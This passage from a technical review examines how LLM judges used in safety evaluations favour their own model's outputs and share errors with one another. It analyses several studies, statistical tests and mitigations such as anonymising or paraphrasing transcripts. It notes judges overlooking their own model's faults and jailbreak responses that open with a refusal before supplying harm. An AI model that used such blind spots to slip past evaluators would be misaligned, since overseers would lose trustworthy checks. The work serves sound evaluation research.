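After adjustment for leniency, GPT-5 rated itself 4.6 points higher than the reference did. This matters more in practice, since a developer is more likely to use a judge of that strength. Some of the gap may not be favouritism, because the two Claude judges also rated GPT-5 higher than the reference did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points after the same adjustment. If the Claude judges were recognising real quality that the reference missed, about 3 of the 4.6 points would be specific to GPT-5 judging itself.

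The two judges rank in the opposite order on the study's other measure. GPT-5 passed its own failures 1.54 times as often as unrelated models' failures, compared with 1.16 times for Gemma 3 4B. A judge that already makes many errors can have a small ratio and still change a score substantially.

Using this reference may also understate bias because the five judges that voted on it included one from each family, which pulls their measured self-preference towards zero. Qwen 3 235B matched the reference on 94% of criteria and shifted its own score by only 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because its own votes helped form the reference. The researchers acknowledge this underestimate.

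Self-preference varied by criterion in a regression that adjusted for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. It was stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and deduct points from the target if the judge finds it. It was stronger still on some topics, including communication, global health and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

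The result for negative criteria is a concern for safety evaluations, because many of their rubrics require the judge to decide whether the target did something wrong. A judge that tends to overlook faults in its own model's answers would miss the failures that such a rubric is meant to catch. However, errors were measured against the models' majority vote, so the pattern might be different with human labels.

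### Recalculating the largest reported premium

Keeman and Keeman reported the largest premium in this group of studies, +0.99 for Gemini on a scale of 0 to 5. Much of it was leniency. Correcting for leniency also changes the results for GPT and Claude, whose slightly negative premiums they describe as mild self-criticism.

Across all 3,000 messages, Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, compared with 4.05 from GPT and 3.67 from Claude. Gemini's overall leniency gap is therefore 4.56 − (4.05 + 3.67) ÷ 2 = +0.70. The table subtracts each judge's overall gap. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

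| Judge | Reported premium | Overall leniency gap | Premium minus overall gap | Premium minus gap on other models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.29 | +0.44 |
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.64 | +0.52 | +0.77 |

The last column is the better estimate because it uses only the other models' messages, as in the correction described earlier. A judge's overall gap includes its own messages, which make up a third of the total, so subtracting that gap also removes a third of the self-preference.

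Either way, the order changes, and Claude goes from mildly self-critical to the judge with the largest apparent self-preference. It scored other models' messages far lower than the other judges did, but scored its own only slightly lower.

Much of Claude's figure comes from its low scores for Gemini's messages. It gave them an average of 2.68, while GPT gave them about 3.64. To exclude Gemini's messages, one can compare the Claude and Gemini judges only on messages written by Claude and GPT. The published averages imply that Claude scored GPT's messages about 0.85 points lower than Gemini did, and its own about 0.36 lower, so Claude still favoured its own messages by about half a point.

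Even this half-point may not be self-preference. Gemini gave the other two models' messages an average of 4.77 out of 5, which left little room to score one model's messages above the other's. If Claude's messages really were better than GPT's, Claude's scores would reflect that more than Gemini's could, and the calculation would count this accurate judging as self-preference.

The same ceiling can exaggerate Gemini's self-preference, because a lenient judge raises the scores of weak messages the most, and both other judges scored Gemini's messages relatively low. The published averages therefore do not establish which of the three judges favours its own messages most, and they lack the uncertainty estimates needed to compare small differences.

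Human ratings could help separate quality from favouritism, but Keeman and Keeman have too few. One psychologist scored the 173 messages used in the comparison, about 6% of the total. Keeman and Keeman compare those scores with the judges' by type of criterion, not by which model wrote the message. They acknowledge that the psychologist had biases, such as leniency towards medical advice that gave no specific dosage.

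Gemini's leniency as a judge affects the results whether or not it favours itself. Keeman and Keeman counted a message as a failure when its score fell below a set threshold. On crisis handling, Gemini flagged 9.7% of the relevant messages as failures, while GPT flagged 26.7% and Claude 30.8%. On keeping appropriate boundaries with the user, Gemini flagged 5.4%, GPT 28.6% and Claude 19.5%. An evaluator who used Gemini alone would report far fewer failures for the three models combined than one who used GPT or Claude alone.

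In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm in hand. The reply was warm but did not offer crisis resources or involve a parent who was there, and Gemini gave it full marks for crisis handling. A Claude model had written the reply, so Gemini was not favouring its own output. The average of the three judges' scores was still above 3, higher than the failure threshold of 2.5, so averaging hid the failure.

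The flag rates alone do not show which judge is right, because some of Claude's and GPT's flags may be false alarms. The psychologist's ratings suggest that Gemini is too lenient. On crisis handling, Gemini's scores averaged 1.89 points above the psychologist's, while GPT's averaged 0.11 below and Claude's 0.40 below. But this comparison covers only about 11 messages.

### Changing the stated author

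The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a self-preference evaluation, which varies the stated author of the text that Claude judges.

Tests of this kind measure

effect of the label = score when the prompt names Claude as the author − score when it names another model

A result near zero would mean that Claude does not give text higher scores just because it is labeled as Claude's. That would be useful to know, since transcripts and evaluation prompts often name the target. But if the text is the same under both labels, the test cannot detect bias toward features of the text itself. For example, a judge that adds a point to all text in its own style would add it to both scores.

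A near-zero result would also not show whether the judge favors outputs that the context implies it wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that a stated label had little effect on a judge's ratings of insecure code, but that placing the code in the judge's own earlier turn could make it much more lenient. The test would miss errors that the judge shares with the model it evaluates, because the judge would approve them under either name. To measure the effects of style and shared errors, a developer would need to compare its judge's ratings with those of unrelated judges or with human labels on the same outputs.

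### Why the results differ

Four of the studies can be roughly compared on a common scale. The figures below show how much judges favoured their own model, and a positive number means the judge gave it a better score than expected. The DistressBench figures are adjusted for the part of the effect that its method misses, and the Keeman and Keeman figures come from the last column of the earlier table.

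| Study | What the judge decides | Favour towards its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Whether a reply meets a specific criterion | −1.4 to +1.9 points out of 100 |
| HealthBench test | Whether an answer meets a criterion, some of them subjective | −2.1 to +10.9 points out of 100 |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5, then pass or fail | About 7 fewer flags per 100 responses, if it would otherwise flag 30 |
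| Keeman and Keeman | A score from 0 to 5 | −2 to +15 points out of 100 |

The differences probably depend partly on how much freedom the rubric gives the judge. Many DistressBench criteria require something definite, such as a crisis number, which leaves little room for taste. In a second experiment, Rein and colleagues had models judge without the criterion. They showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, alongside a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send, without saying who had written either.

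The models chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when a clinician had edited it and 34.0% of the time when another model had written it. Yet when shown the criterion, they could usually identify the reply that met it. Cases where a model could identify that reply but had not preferred it accounted for 85% of the weight lost on failed criteria.

This experiment does not measure self-preference directly, because a reply that fails one criterion may still be better overall. A direct measure would also need unrelated judges to compare the same pairs. Models chose a relative's reply less often (27.7%) than an unrelated model's (33.9%), which is some evidence against family preference. But the experiment does suggest that a judge's own preferences have more influence when it is asked only which reply is better.

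A specific rubric cannot be the whole explanation, because HealthBench also uses yes-or-no criteria and GPT-5 still gained several points there. Agreement among Keeman and Keeman's three judges also varied by type of question. All three agreed on 93% of messages about whether a crisis was present, but they disagreed widely about how well the target had handled it.

The scoring scale also affects the results. On CAREBench, a judge that gives whole-number scores passes a response at 1 and fails it at 2, so slight leniency can change the verdict. In Keeman and Keeman's study, many scores were close to the maximum, which hid differences in quality and distorted the comparison between judges.

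The choice of estimator can change the conclusion even when the verdicts stay the same. In CAREBench, the effect was clear only after the researchers adjusted for the judges' strictness and the targets' failure rates. In Keeman and Keeman's data, subtracting leniency changed the sign of Claude's result.

A judge's developer does not reliably predict how much the judge will favor itself. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no self-preference on DistressBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its own HealthBench score by 1.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the recalculated figure in Keeman and Keeman's study was 15 points out of 100, though the ceiling effect makes it unreliable. None of these studies tried the same judge on several safety rubrics, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the model and how much from the task. Until one does, a null result supports trusting the judge tested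 on the rubric used, but is much weaker evidence about a newer version of the judge or a different kind of failure.

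## How to test whether scores reflect the shared method of measurement

The tests described so far compare how a judge treats its own model with how it treats other models, so they cannot detect an error that every judge makes on every target. Psychologists call a similar problem with questionnaires common-method bias. Two measures can correlate because they share a method, even if the things they measure are unrelated.

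Suppose a judge scores 500 transcripts for deception and sycophancy, and the two scores correlate at 0.5. This may be because models that flatter users also deceive them more often, or because the judge gives transcripts with a certain tone worse scores for both.

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) lists several ways this happens with people. An employee who rates both a manager's supportiveness and the team's performance may like the manager, may want to give consistent answers, or may believe that supportive managers get good results. Any of these would make the two ratings correlate, however the team actually performed.

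They estimate the size of the effect with this formula:

observed correlation = r(traits) × √(t₁t₂) + r(methods) × √(m₁m₂)

Here t is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the trait, m is the share that comes from the method, and r is the true correlation between the two traits or the two methods. For typical attitude measures, t is about 0.30, m is about 0.41 and the methods correlate at about 0.56. Measured this way, two unrelated attitudes would show a correlation of 0.23, and two perfectly correlated attitudes would show only 0.52, because noise and method effects account for most of the variance in each score.

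*Common Method Bias*, a later review (Podsakoff et al., 2024), averaged seven meta-analyses and found that measurement method accounted for 24% of the variance in scores. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* reanalysed 216 correlations from information-systems research and concluded that shared method inflates a correlation by about 0.10 or less.

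Differences in leniency between language-model judges can produce large method effects. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), they accounted for over 94% of the variance in a benchmark score at the default setting. However, a judge that adds one point to every score does not create a correlation between deception and sycophancy, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. The tests in this section are meant to detect judge effects that vary from transcript to transcript, such as lower scores for a certain tone.

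### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating every measure with every other. A high correlation between traits measured by only one method could come from the traits or the method. If only one trait is measured, agreement between methods could mean that both measure the trait or that both make the same errors.

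The table shows invented correlations for a small safety evaluation. Judges A and B, from different model families, and a group of human raters score the same transcripts for deception and sycophancy. The values in brackets are reliabilities, which are the correlations between each measure and a repeat of the same measure.

| | A: deception | A: sycophancy | B: deception | B: sycophancy | Humans: deception | Humans: sycophancy |
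|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deception | (0.80) | | | | | |
| A: sycophancy | 0.51 | (0.80) | | | | |
| B: deception | 0.60 | 0.31 | (0.80) | | | |
| B: sycophancy | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.51 | (0.80) | | |
| Humans: deception | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Humans: sycophancy | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Different methods should agree on the same trait. Here the two judges correlate at 0.60 on deception, and each judge correlates with the humans at 0.48.
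2. That agreement should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, which is 0.31 between the judges and 0.10 between a judge and the humans.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, which is 0.51 within each judge.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. This requirement says little until there are at least three traits.

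Judge A's deception score fails the third requirement because it correlates more strongly with Judge A's sycophancy score (0.51) than with the human score for deception (0.48). An evaluator with only the two judges would miss this failure, since 0.60 is higher than both 0.51 and 0.31.

Method variance shows up as a higher correlation between two traits when the same method measures both than when different methods do. Judge A's deception score correlates at 0.51 with its own sycophancy score but at 0.31 with judge B's sycophancy score. The corresponding figures in Campbell and Fiske's illustration are 0.51 and 0.22.

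The human columns also make it possible to detect a method effect that the two judges share. Scores for different traits correlate at 0.31 between the judges but only 0.10 between a judge and the humans. In the invented data, 24% of the variance in each judge's scores is common to both families and absent from the human scores. This shared variance adds 0.24 to every correlation between the judges. Without it, their deception scores would correlate at 0.36 instead of 0.60.

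Campbell and Fiske noted that when two methods overlap, every correlation between them rises, including the ones that look like evidence of validity. They recommend checking how far same-trait correlations exceed different-trait ones. Here that difference is 0.60 − 0.31 = 0.29, so the judges distinguish deception from sycophancy, but their agreement of 0.60 overstates how well they measure either.

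Results from a single method can look convincing on their own. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Some evaluations of language models don't rule out a bias shared by all the models doing the rating. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) checked a rubric for empathic support by asking four other models, three of them from different families than the judge, to rate 50 conversations without the rubric. Their average rating correlated at 0.748 with the rubric score, which the paper presents as evidence that the rubric measures more than the original judge's stylistic preferences. That inference is reasonable for preferences specific to that judge. But the check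 covered one trait and used no human raters, so a preference for warm prose shared by all five models would produce the same result.

The choice of methods to compare depends on what the evaluator suspects is affecting the scores. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies the matrix to language models but mostly treats changes to the prompt as the methods. To test for overlap between judges, the methods need to include judges from different model families and at least one measure that does not come from a language model.

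A judge should score each trait in a separate conversation, since its first score could otherwise influence its second. The evaluator also needs enough transcripts to distinguish the correlations in the matrix. With 100 transcripts, the margin of error on a correlation near 0.5 is about 0.15, so an evaluator could not tell 0.48 from 0.51. Even the gap between 0.31 and 0.10 would be borderline, but 400 transcripts would make it fairly clear.

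### Why repeatable scores can still be wrong

Developers often justify using a judge by showing that it gives the same verdict twice. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Running one judge twice therefore tests reliability. Comparing it with a sibling model is only slightly closer to a test of validity, while comparing it with human raters or a check run by code is much closer.

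High repeatability does not show that a judge's scores are valid, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs of answers repeatedly, its test-retest reliability was 0.992 out of 1, the highest of the 16 judges tested for this. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often, but Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 62% of the time.

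Another common statistic, internal consistency, is high when responses that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten items. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. The internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

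The near-match did not mean that the judge was accurate. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers, but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Random errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within certain questions and answers, which raised it again. In simulations that held the judge's overall error rate fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient therefore reflects the set of answers more than the judge. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false acceptances and false rejections, which requires correct labels.

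Repeating a judgment measures only the noise in the earlier sum of trait, method and noise. A method bias that recurs every time makes the scores look more reliable.

### Statistical checks and their weaknesses

Many evaluations have only one judge and no human scores, so nobody can build the full matrix. Psychologists have developed several statistical checks for data from a single source, but all have serious weaknesses.

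Harman's single-factor test is the simplest. The researcher runs a factor analysis on all the scores to find a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between them. If one factor accounts for more than half of the variance, the researcher concludes that method bias is a problem. Otherwise, the data pass the test.

The test can miss a large bias. Suppose a judge scores ten unrelated behaviours, and 40% of the variance in every score comes from its general impression of the transcript. Each pair of scores then correlates at 0.40, and the largest factor, calculated as a principal component, accounts for

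(1 + 9 × 0.40) ÷ 10 = 46%

The data pass the test, even though the judge's general impression produced every correlation. The test can also indicate bias where there is none when behaviours really are correlated, because a strong real trait produces a dominant factor too. The threshold of half is arbitrary, and the test does not remove the bias it detects. In their 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues advise against using it in any situation.

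A marker variable is a measure that should have nothing to do with the traits of interest. Lindell and Whitney (2001), in *Accounting for common method variance in cross-sectional research designs*, proposed using its correlation with the other measures as an estimate of the method effect. In the simplest version,

adjusted correlation = (r − r_marker) ÷ (1 − r_marker)

Suppose judge A also rates how much each transcript is about travel, on the same scale, and this rating correlates at 0.10 with its other scores. Adjusting for this lowers the correlation between its deception and sycophancy scores from 0.51 to (0.51 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.46. But in the invented data, the traits account for only about 0.07 of the original correlation, so most of the bias remains. The adjustment misses it because a judge's dislike of a certain tone has little effect on its travel ratings.

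The 2003 review makes this objection using shoe size as an example. An employee's reported shoe size is unrelated to leadership and performance, so it qualifies as a marker, but it cannot reveal the employee's belief that supportive managers get better results. A marker that requires the same kind of judgment, such as the overall quality of the writing, would pick up more of the bias but might also actually be related to the traits.

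Researchers often choose marker variables badly. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* reviewed 398 articles that used the marker-variable technique and found inappropriate markers and inadequate reporting. *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, however, calls the technique convenient and effective. But where its low estimate of bias relies on markers, that estimate could leave out any bias the markers fail to detect.

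*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a related method that may be more useful for rubrics. It mixes a rubric's real criteria with decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring subject. Good criteria should score as more relevant to the task than the decoys. Decoys could also test a judge's scores. If transcripts that fail on deception also tend to fail on an unrelated decoy, the scores probably reflect the judge's general impression of each transcript.

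The third approach uses a statistical model in which each score depends on its own trait and on a factor common to all the scores, which is meant to represent the method. But if deception and sycophancy really are correlated, the common factor will also absorb some of that correlation. In a simulation cited by the 2024 review, this technique correctly identified whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time.

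With data from several methods, a researcher can fit a model that gives each method its own factor. The 2003 review considers this the strongest statistical approach in principle, but warns that such models are often difficult to estimate. The 2024 review concludes that none of the most popular techniques is a satisfactory solution. It favours preventing the problem by collecting measures from different sources, preferably at different times.

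### When the respondent and the rater are both language models

Those remedies work less well for language models. A delay between questions works for people partly because their mood changes and they forget their earlier answers. A new conversation clears a model's earlier answers but not the preferences it learned in training.

Using different sources is also less reliable with models than with people. When people and their colleagues rate the same behaviour, they at least draw on separate experiences. A target and a judge may have learned from much of the same text, so the target's description of itself and the judge's assessment can agree for reasons unrelated to the target's behaviour.

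*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a possible example. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, covering traits such as caution and deference, and collected 2,500 of their responses to ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No judge rated a model from its own provider, which rules out direct self-preference.

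The questionnaire was internally very consistent, with coefficients of at least 0.93 for all five traits. But its scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with the human ratings of behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings.

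If a single trait explained all three measures, the correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings should be at least about 0.31, the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59). The observed correlation is 0.18, which suggests that the self-reports and the judges' ratings share something that the human ratings lack. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the link between the self-reports and the judges' ratings.

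This is weak evidence for a shared method effect. With only 25 models, Contreras could not rule out that a single trait explains the results, and the pattern appeared on only one of the five traits. On verbosity, the self-reports matched the humans better than the judges (0.40 against 0.20). Still, a developer who checked the questionnaire only against other models would have found good support for the responsiveness scores and would have missed the disagreement with people.

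### Estimating the error that judges share

Comparing judges' scores with human labels can reveal errors the judges share, but only if the labels don't contain the same errors. Annotators might favor the same polished prose that the judges do, or might have used a language model to help with labeling. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate the shared error without assuming that any anchor, such as a set of human labels, is free of it.

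The model describes each judge's score J and each anchor's score A as

J = t + c + e

A = t + λc + u

Here t is the quality being measured, such as the severity of a failure in a safety evaluation. The error common to all the judges is c, while e and u are separate errors for each judge and anchor. The number λ is the fraction of c that the anchor also contains, from 0 for a clean anchor to 1 for one that contains all of it.

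The method uses covariances, which measure how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Unlike correlations, they depend on the units of the scale. With T for the variance of t and C for the variance of c, the model implies

- covariance between two judges: K = T + C
- covariance between anchor 1 and the judges: M₁ = T + λ₁C
- covariance between anchor 2 and the judges: M₂ = T + λ₂C
- covariance between the two anchors: P = T + λ₁λ₂C

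The separate errors disappear because they are unrelated to one another. Subtracting T from each line leaves only the parts due to c, and these satisfy

(K − T)(P − T) = (M₁ − T)(M₂ − T)

When both sides are multiplied out, T² cancels, which gives

T = (KP − M₁M₂) ÷ (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose the judges have a covariance of 1.8 with each other, the anchors have covariances of 1.2 and 1.0 with the judges, and the anchors have a covariance of 1.0 with each other. Then

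T = (1.8 × 1.0 − 1.2 × 1.0) ÷ (1.8 + 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.0) = 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0

C = 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8

The first anchor has λ₁ = (1.2 − 1.0) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so it contains a quarter of the judges' common error. The second has λ₂ = 0, so it contains none of it.

In this example, 44% of the variance the judges share is error (0.8 ÷ 1.8). Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because even the average of an unlimited number of them would correlate with true quality at only √(1.0 ÷ 1.8), or about 0.75.

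An evaluator who wrongly assumed that the first anchor was clean would take its covariance of 1.2 as the quality variance and estimate the judges' common error as 0.6 instead of 0.8. In Sunkavalli's simulations, trusting a contaminated anchor could also make a second contaminated anchor look completely clean.

The formula fails if either anchor contains all of the judges' common error (λ = 1), because the anchor then adds no outside information and the denominator becomes zero. The estimates are very unstable when λ is close to 1. Labels that annotators largely copied from a judge would have this problem.

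### Checking the model, and comparing judge families

The formula gives a number even when its assumptions are wrong, so Sunkavalli provides three tests.

Test A needs at least three judges and checks whether the scores from every pair have roughly the same covariance. If three pairs have covariances of 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2, the judges probably respond differently to quality or to the common error, and no single value of K describes them.

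Test B needs at least three anchors. It estimates the quality variance from each pair of anchors and checks whether the estimates match. A mismatch suggests that some anchors share an error that the statistical model doesn't include.

Test C is the most relevant to related judges. It compares the covariance between judges from the same family with the covariance between judges from different families. If a family has an extra error of its own, with variance F, then

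within-family covariance = T + C + F

cross-family covariance = T + C

Subtracting the cross-family covariance from the within-family covariance gives F, the variance of the family error. If the cross-family covariance is 1.8, as before, and the within-family covariance is 2.1, F is 0.3. The test requires at least two families, with at least two judges from one of them, but no anchors or human labels.

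The comparison also suggests calculating K only from judges in different families. Suppose an evaluator used two judges from the same family, with a covariance of 2.1. The formula would still give a quality variance of 1.0, because the second anchor is clean, but it would give a common error of 1.1 for the judges instead of 0.8. The first anchor would then seem to contain 18% of that error instead of 25%, so it would look cleaner than it is.

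In simulations with six judges from three families and 4,000 items, Test C detected a family error in all 100 datasets at each strength tested, and falsely detected one in 4 of the 100 datasets that had none. Using only cross-family pairs removed almost all of the resulting bias. These simulations followed the model's assumptions, so real judges may give less clear results. For example, two siblings that both use more of the scale than other judges could have a higher covariance without sharing any extra error.

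A large gap is a good reason not to count two siblings as independent judges. A small gap is less informative, because it shows only that relatives share little error beyond what all the judges share. The earlier evidence on frontier judges showed that errors can be about as correlated across providers as within one. Test C would then show no family error, even if the error common to all the judges was large.

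### What these tests cannot detect

An error that affects every judge and every anchor equally looks exactly like quality. Suppose the judges and annotators all overrate warm but empty replies, and this adds 0.3 to every covariance in the example. The values become 2.1, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.3, and the formula gives

T = (2.1 × 1.3 − 1.5 × 1.3) ÷ (2.1 + 1.3 − 1.5 − 1.3) = 0.78 ÷ 0.6 = 1.3

The estimated quality variance rises from 1.0 to 1.3, while the judges' common error stays at 0.8. None of the three tests would detect the problem. Only an anchor without this error, such as a check of what happened to the user, could reveal it.

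Results from a panel of judges in a single family cannot rule out contamination either. The panel has no cross-family pairs for Test C, and an error that affects all its members equally leaves their covariances equal, so the panel passes Test A despite the error. Sunkavalli advises treating any low estimate of contamination from such a panel as unverified.

The same problem arises when judges from different families all use the same prompt template. An error caused by the template raises every covariance between judges equally, so no comparison within the panel can isolate it. Sunkavalli says not to use the estimator on such panels, even if they pass the tests. Safety evaluations normally give every judge the same rubric and instructions, so this restriction excludes many of them.

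The basic formula also assumes continuous scores, but judges in safety evaluations usually give a yes or no, or a whole number on a short scale. If all the judges and anchors use such scores, the data cannot determine how contaminated an anchor is, however many anchors there are. A modified version of the formula accepts whole-number ratings from the judges but needs at least three anchors with continuous scores.

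Sunkavalli also tested two real panels, and both failed Test A. In one, three people rated 431 stories. That panel's test statistic, which measures how unequal the covariances are, was 0.589, well above the limit of 0.247.

In the other panel, six language models from six providers scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. The panel's statistic was 0.175, above the limit of 0.064. Sunkavalli built three artificial anchors whose errors correlated with the judges' shared error at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimator put these correlations at 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first estimate wrongly indicated that a clean anchor was heavily contaminated, and the last was impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

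The estimates improved to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56 after Sunkavalli used the known answers to adjust for how strongly each judge responded to quality. But an evaluator with those answers would not need the estimator, and the adjusted panel still failed Test A. A more flexible factor model, the usual alternative when judges respond differently to quality, did not recover the correct values either.

No real panel has yet met the conditions for trusting the estimated size of the judges' shared error, so the tests are more useful than the estimate. An evaluator can run Tests A and C on existing verdicts and treat a failure as a warning about the panel, but passing them does not show that the judges are accurate.

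## How to make the judge more independent of the target

Statistical tests can reveal that judges share an error, but removing the error requires a different evaluation design. The options here run roughly from the easiest, which change what the judge reads, to the most independent, which use no judge. The easiest ones mainly reduce favouritism and do little about failures that the judge would not recognise in any model's output.

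### Hide who wrote the transcript

The evaluator deletes the target's name wherever it appears, then gives the judge the transcript as a document in a new conversation. This takes almost no effort, and it removes most of the leniency models show towards actions in their own earlier turns. The judge can still favour familiar wording, and it still gets the same facts wrong as the target.

Deleting too much from what the judge sees can hide a failure. Suppose the target's instructions forbade it to contact customers, but it emailed one. If the evaluator removes those instructions along with the target's name, the email looks harmless to the judge.

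Hiding names can also increase favouritism. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when real names appeared. Small models did the reverse. Large models may correct for favouritism when they can see that an answer is their own. An evaluator can check for this effect by scoring a sample of transcripts with and without names.

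### Reword the transcript

Mahbub and Feng slightly reduced self-preference by changing the wording of the judge's answer, which should help if the judge favours wording that it recognises or can easily predict. They gave four additional judges pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. After another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, Mistral Small picked the right answer in 34% of pairs instead of 27%, and the other three judges improved by about three percentage points. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer in about two-thirds of pairs.

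The edits can reduce a judge's accuracy elsewhere. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek V3 became 2.8% less accurate. The edit may have made it less likely to choose its own answer even when that answer was right. Lower answer quality is an unlikely reason, since human annotators who compared 500 answers before and after the edit saw no difference.

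Rewriting code had larger but uneven effects. A separate model changed the style of each program, and Mahbub and Feng kept only the versions that gave the same output as the original. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose correctly 23% of the time before the rewriting and 55% after. Those percentages would fit 5 and 12 cases out of 22, so they are imprecise. Llama 3.1 70B did not improve against three of its six competitors.

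In a safety evaluation, the exact wording may be the evidence. A paraphrase could replace a command that deletes a backup with "tidied up some files", or omit the dose from dangerous medical advice. The paraphrasing model might also soften harmful text because of its own safety training.

Summaries and excerpts carry a similar risk. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In small samples checked by hand, about a fifth of the responses confirmed as successful jailbreaks opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful material, so a judge that read only the opening would have judged those responses safe.

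Small synonym changes that leave code, numbers and quotations unchanged are safer than full paraphrases. The evaluator should also score the original text. If the two verdicts differ even though the meaning is the same, a person should read the transcript.

### Ask narrower questions

A judge that gives one overall verdict can let a response's style influence how it assesses everything else. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested a way to limit this. The judge made a separate comparison of two responses for each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that won at least three of the five comparisons won overall.

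The responses in each pair were of similar quality. Before the change, the judge LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in both presentation orders in 74% of pairs. When neither response was its own, it chose a response designated in advance 43% of the time, so its self-preference was about 31 percentage points. The five separate questions cut this by 69.9%. The average reduction across the four highly biased judges was 31.5%, so the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

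It is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the question. The researchers describe the original method in one place as a single choice between responses, and in another as separate scores from 0 to 10 on the same five qualities. If the second description is right, the judges were already answering five questions, and the change was from scores to comparisons.

Safety judges usually read one transcript at a time, and they should continue to. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored one or checked it against yes-or-no criteria. But some bias remained even when a program could have verified the criteria. Judges that saw one criterion at a time were slightly more biased than judges that saw the whole list, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure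 easier to explain away.

A rubric of narrow questions also misses any failure that no question covers, so it needs an open question about other harm. The same study found that removing criteria on which judges disagree can help, but in a safety rubric those may be the criteria that catch subtle failures.

### Change the judge's activations

An evaluator with access to the judge's weights can intervene in the judge's computation as it processes a text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families also judged which summary was better. When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if most of them agreed and unjustified otherwise.

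The researchers then built steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the judge's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. One method subtracted the average activations for biased choices from the average for unbiased ones. The other searched for a vector that made the unbiased choice more likely. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad choices. The steered judges were not told who wrote the summaries. The table shows how many of the judge's original choices each method reversed.

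| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector reached 97% because it usually made the judge pick the other summary, even when the judge's original choice was right. Suppose the judge chose its own summary 100 times and was right 70 times. The averaged vector would correct 29 of the 30 mistakes but reverse 61 of the 70 right choices, leaving 38 correct. The optimised vector would leave 66 correct, and fine-tuning would leave 77. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the best of the three, although it removed only half of the bias.

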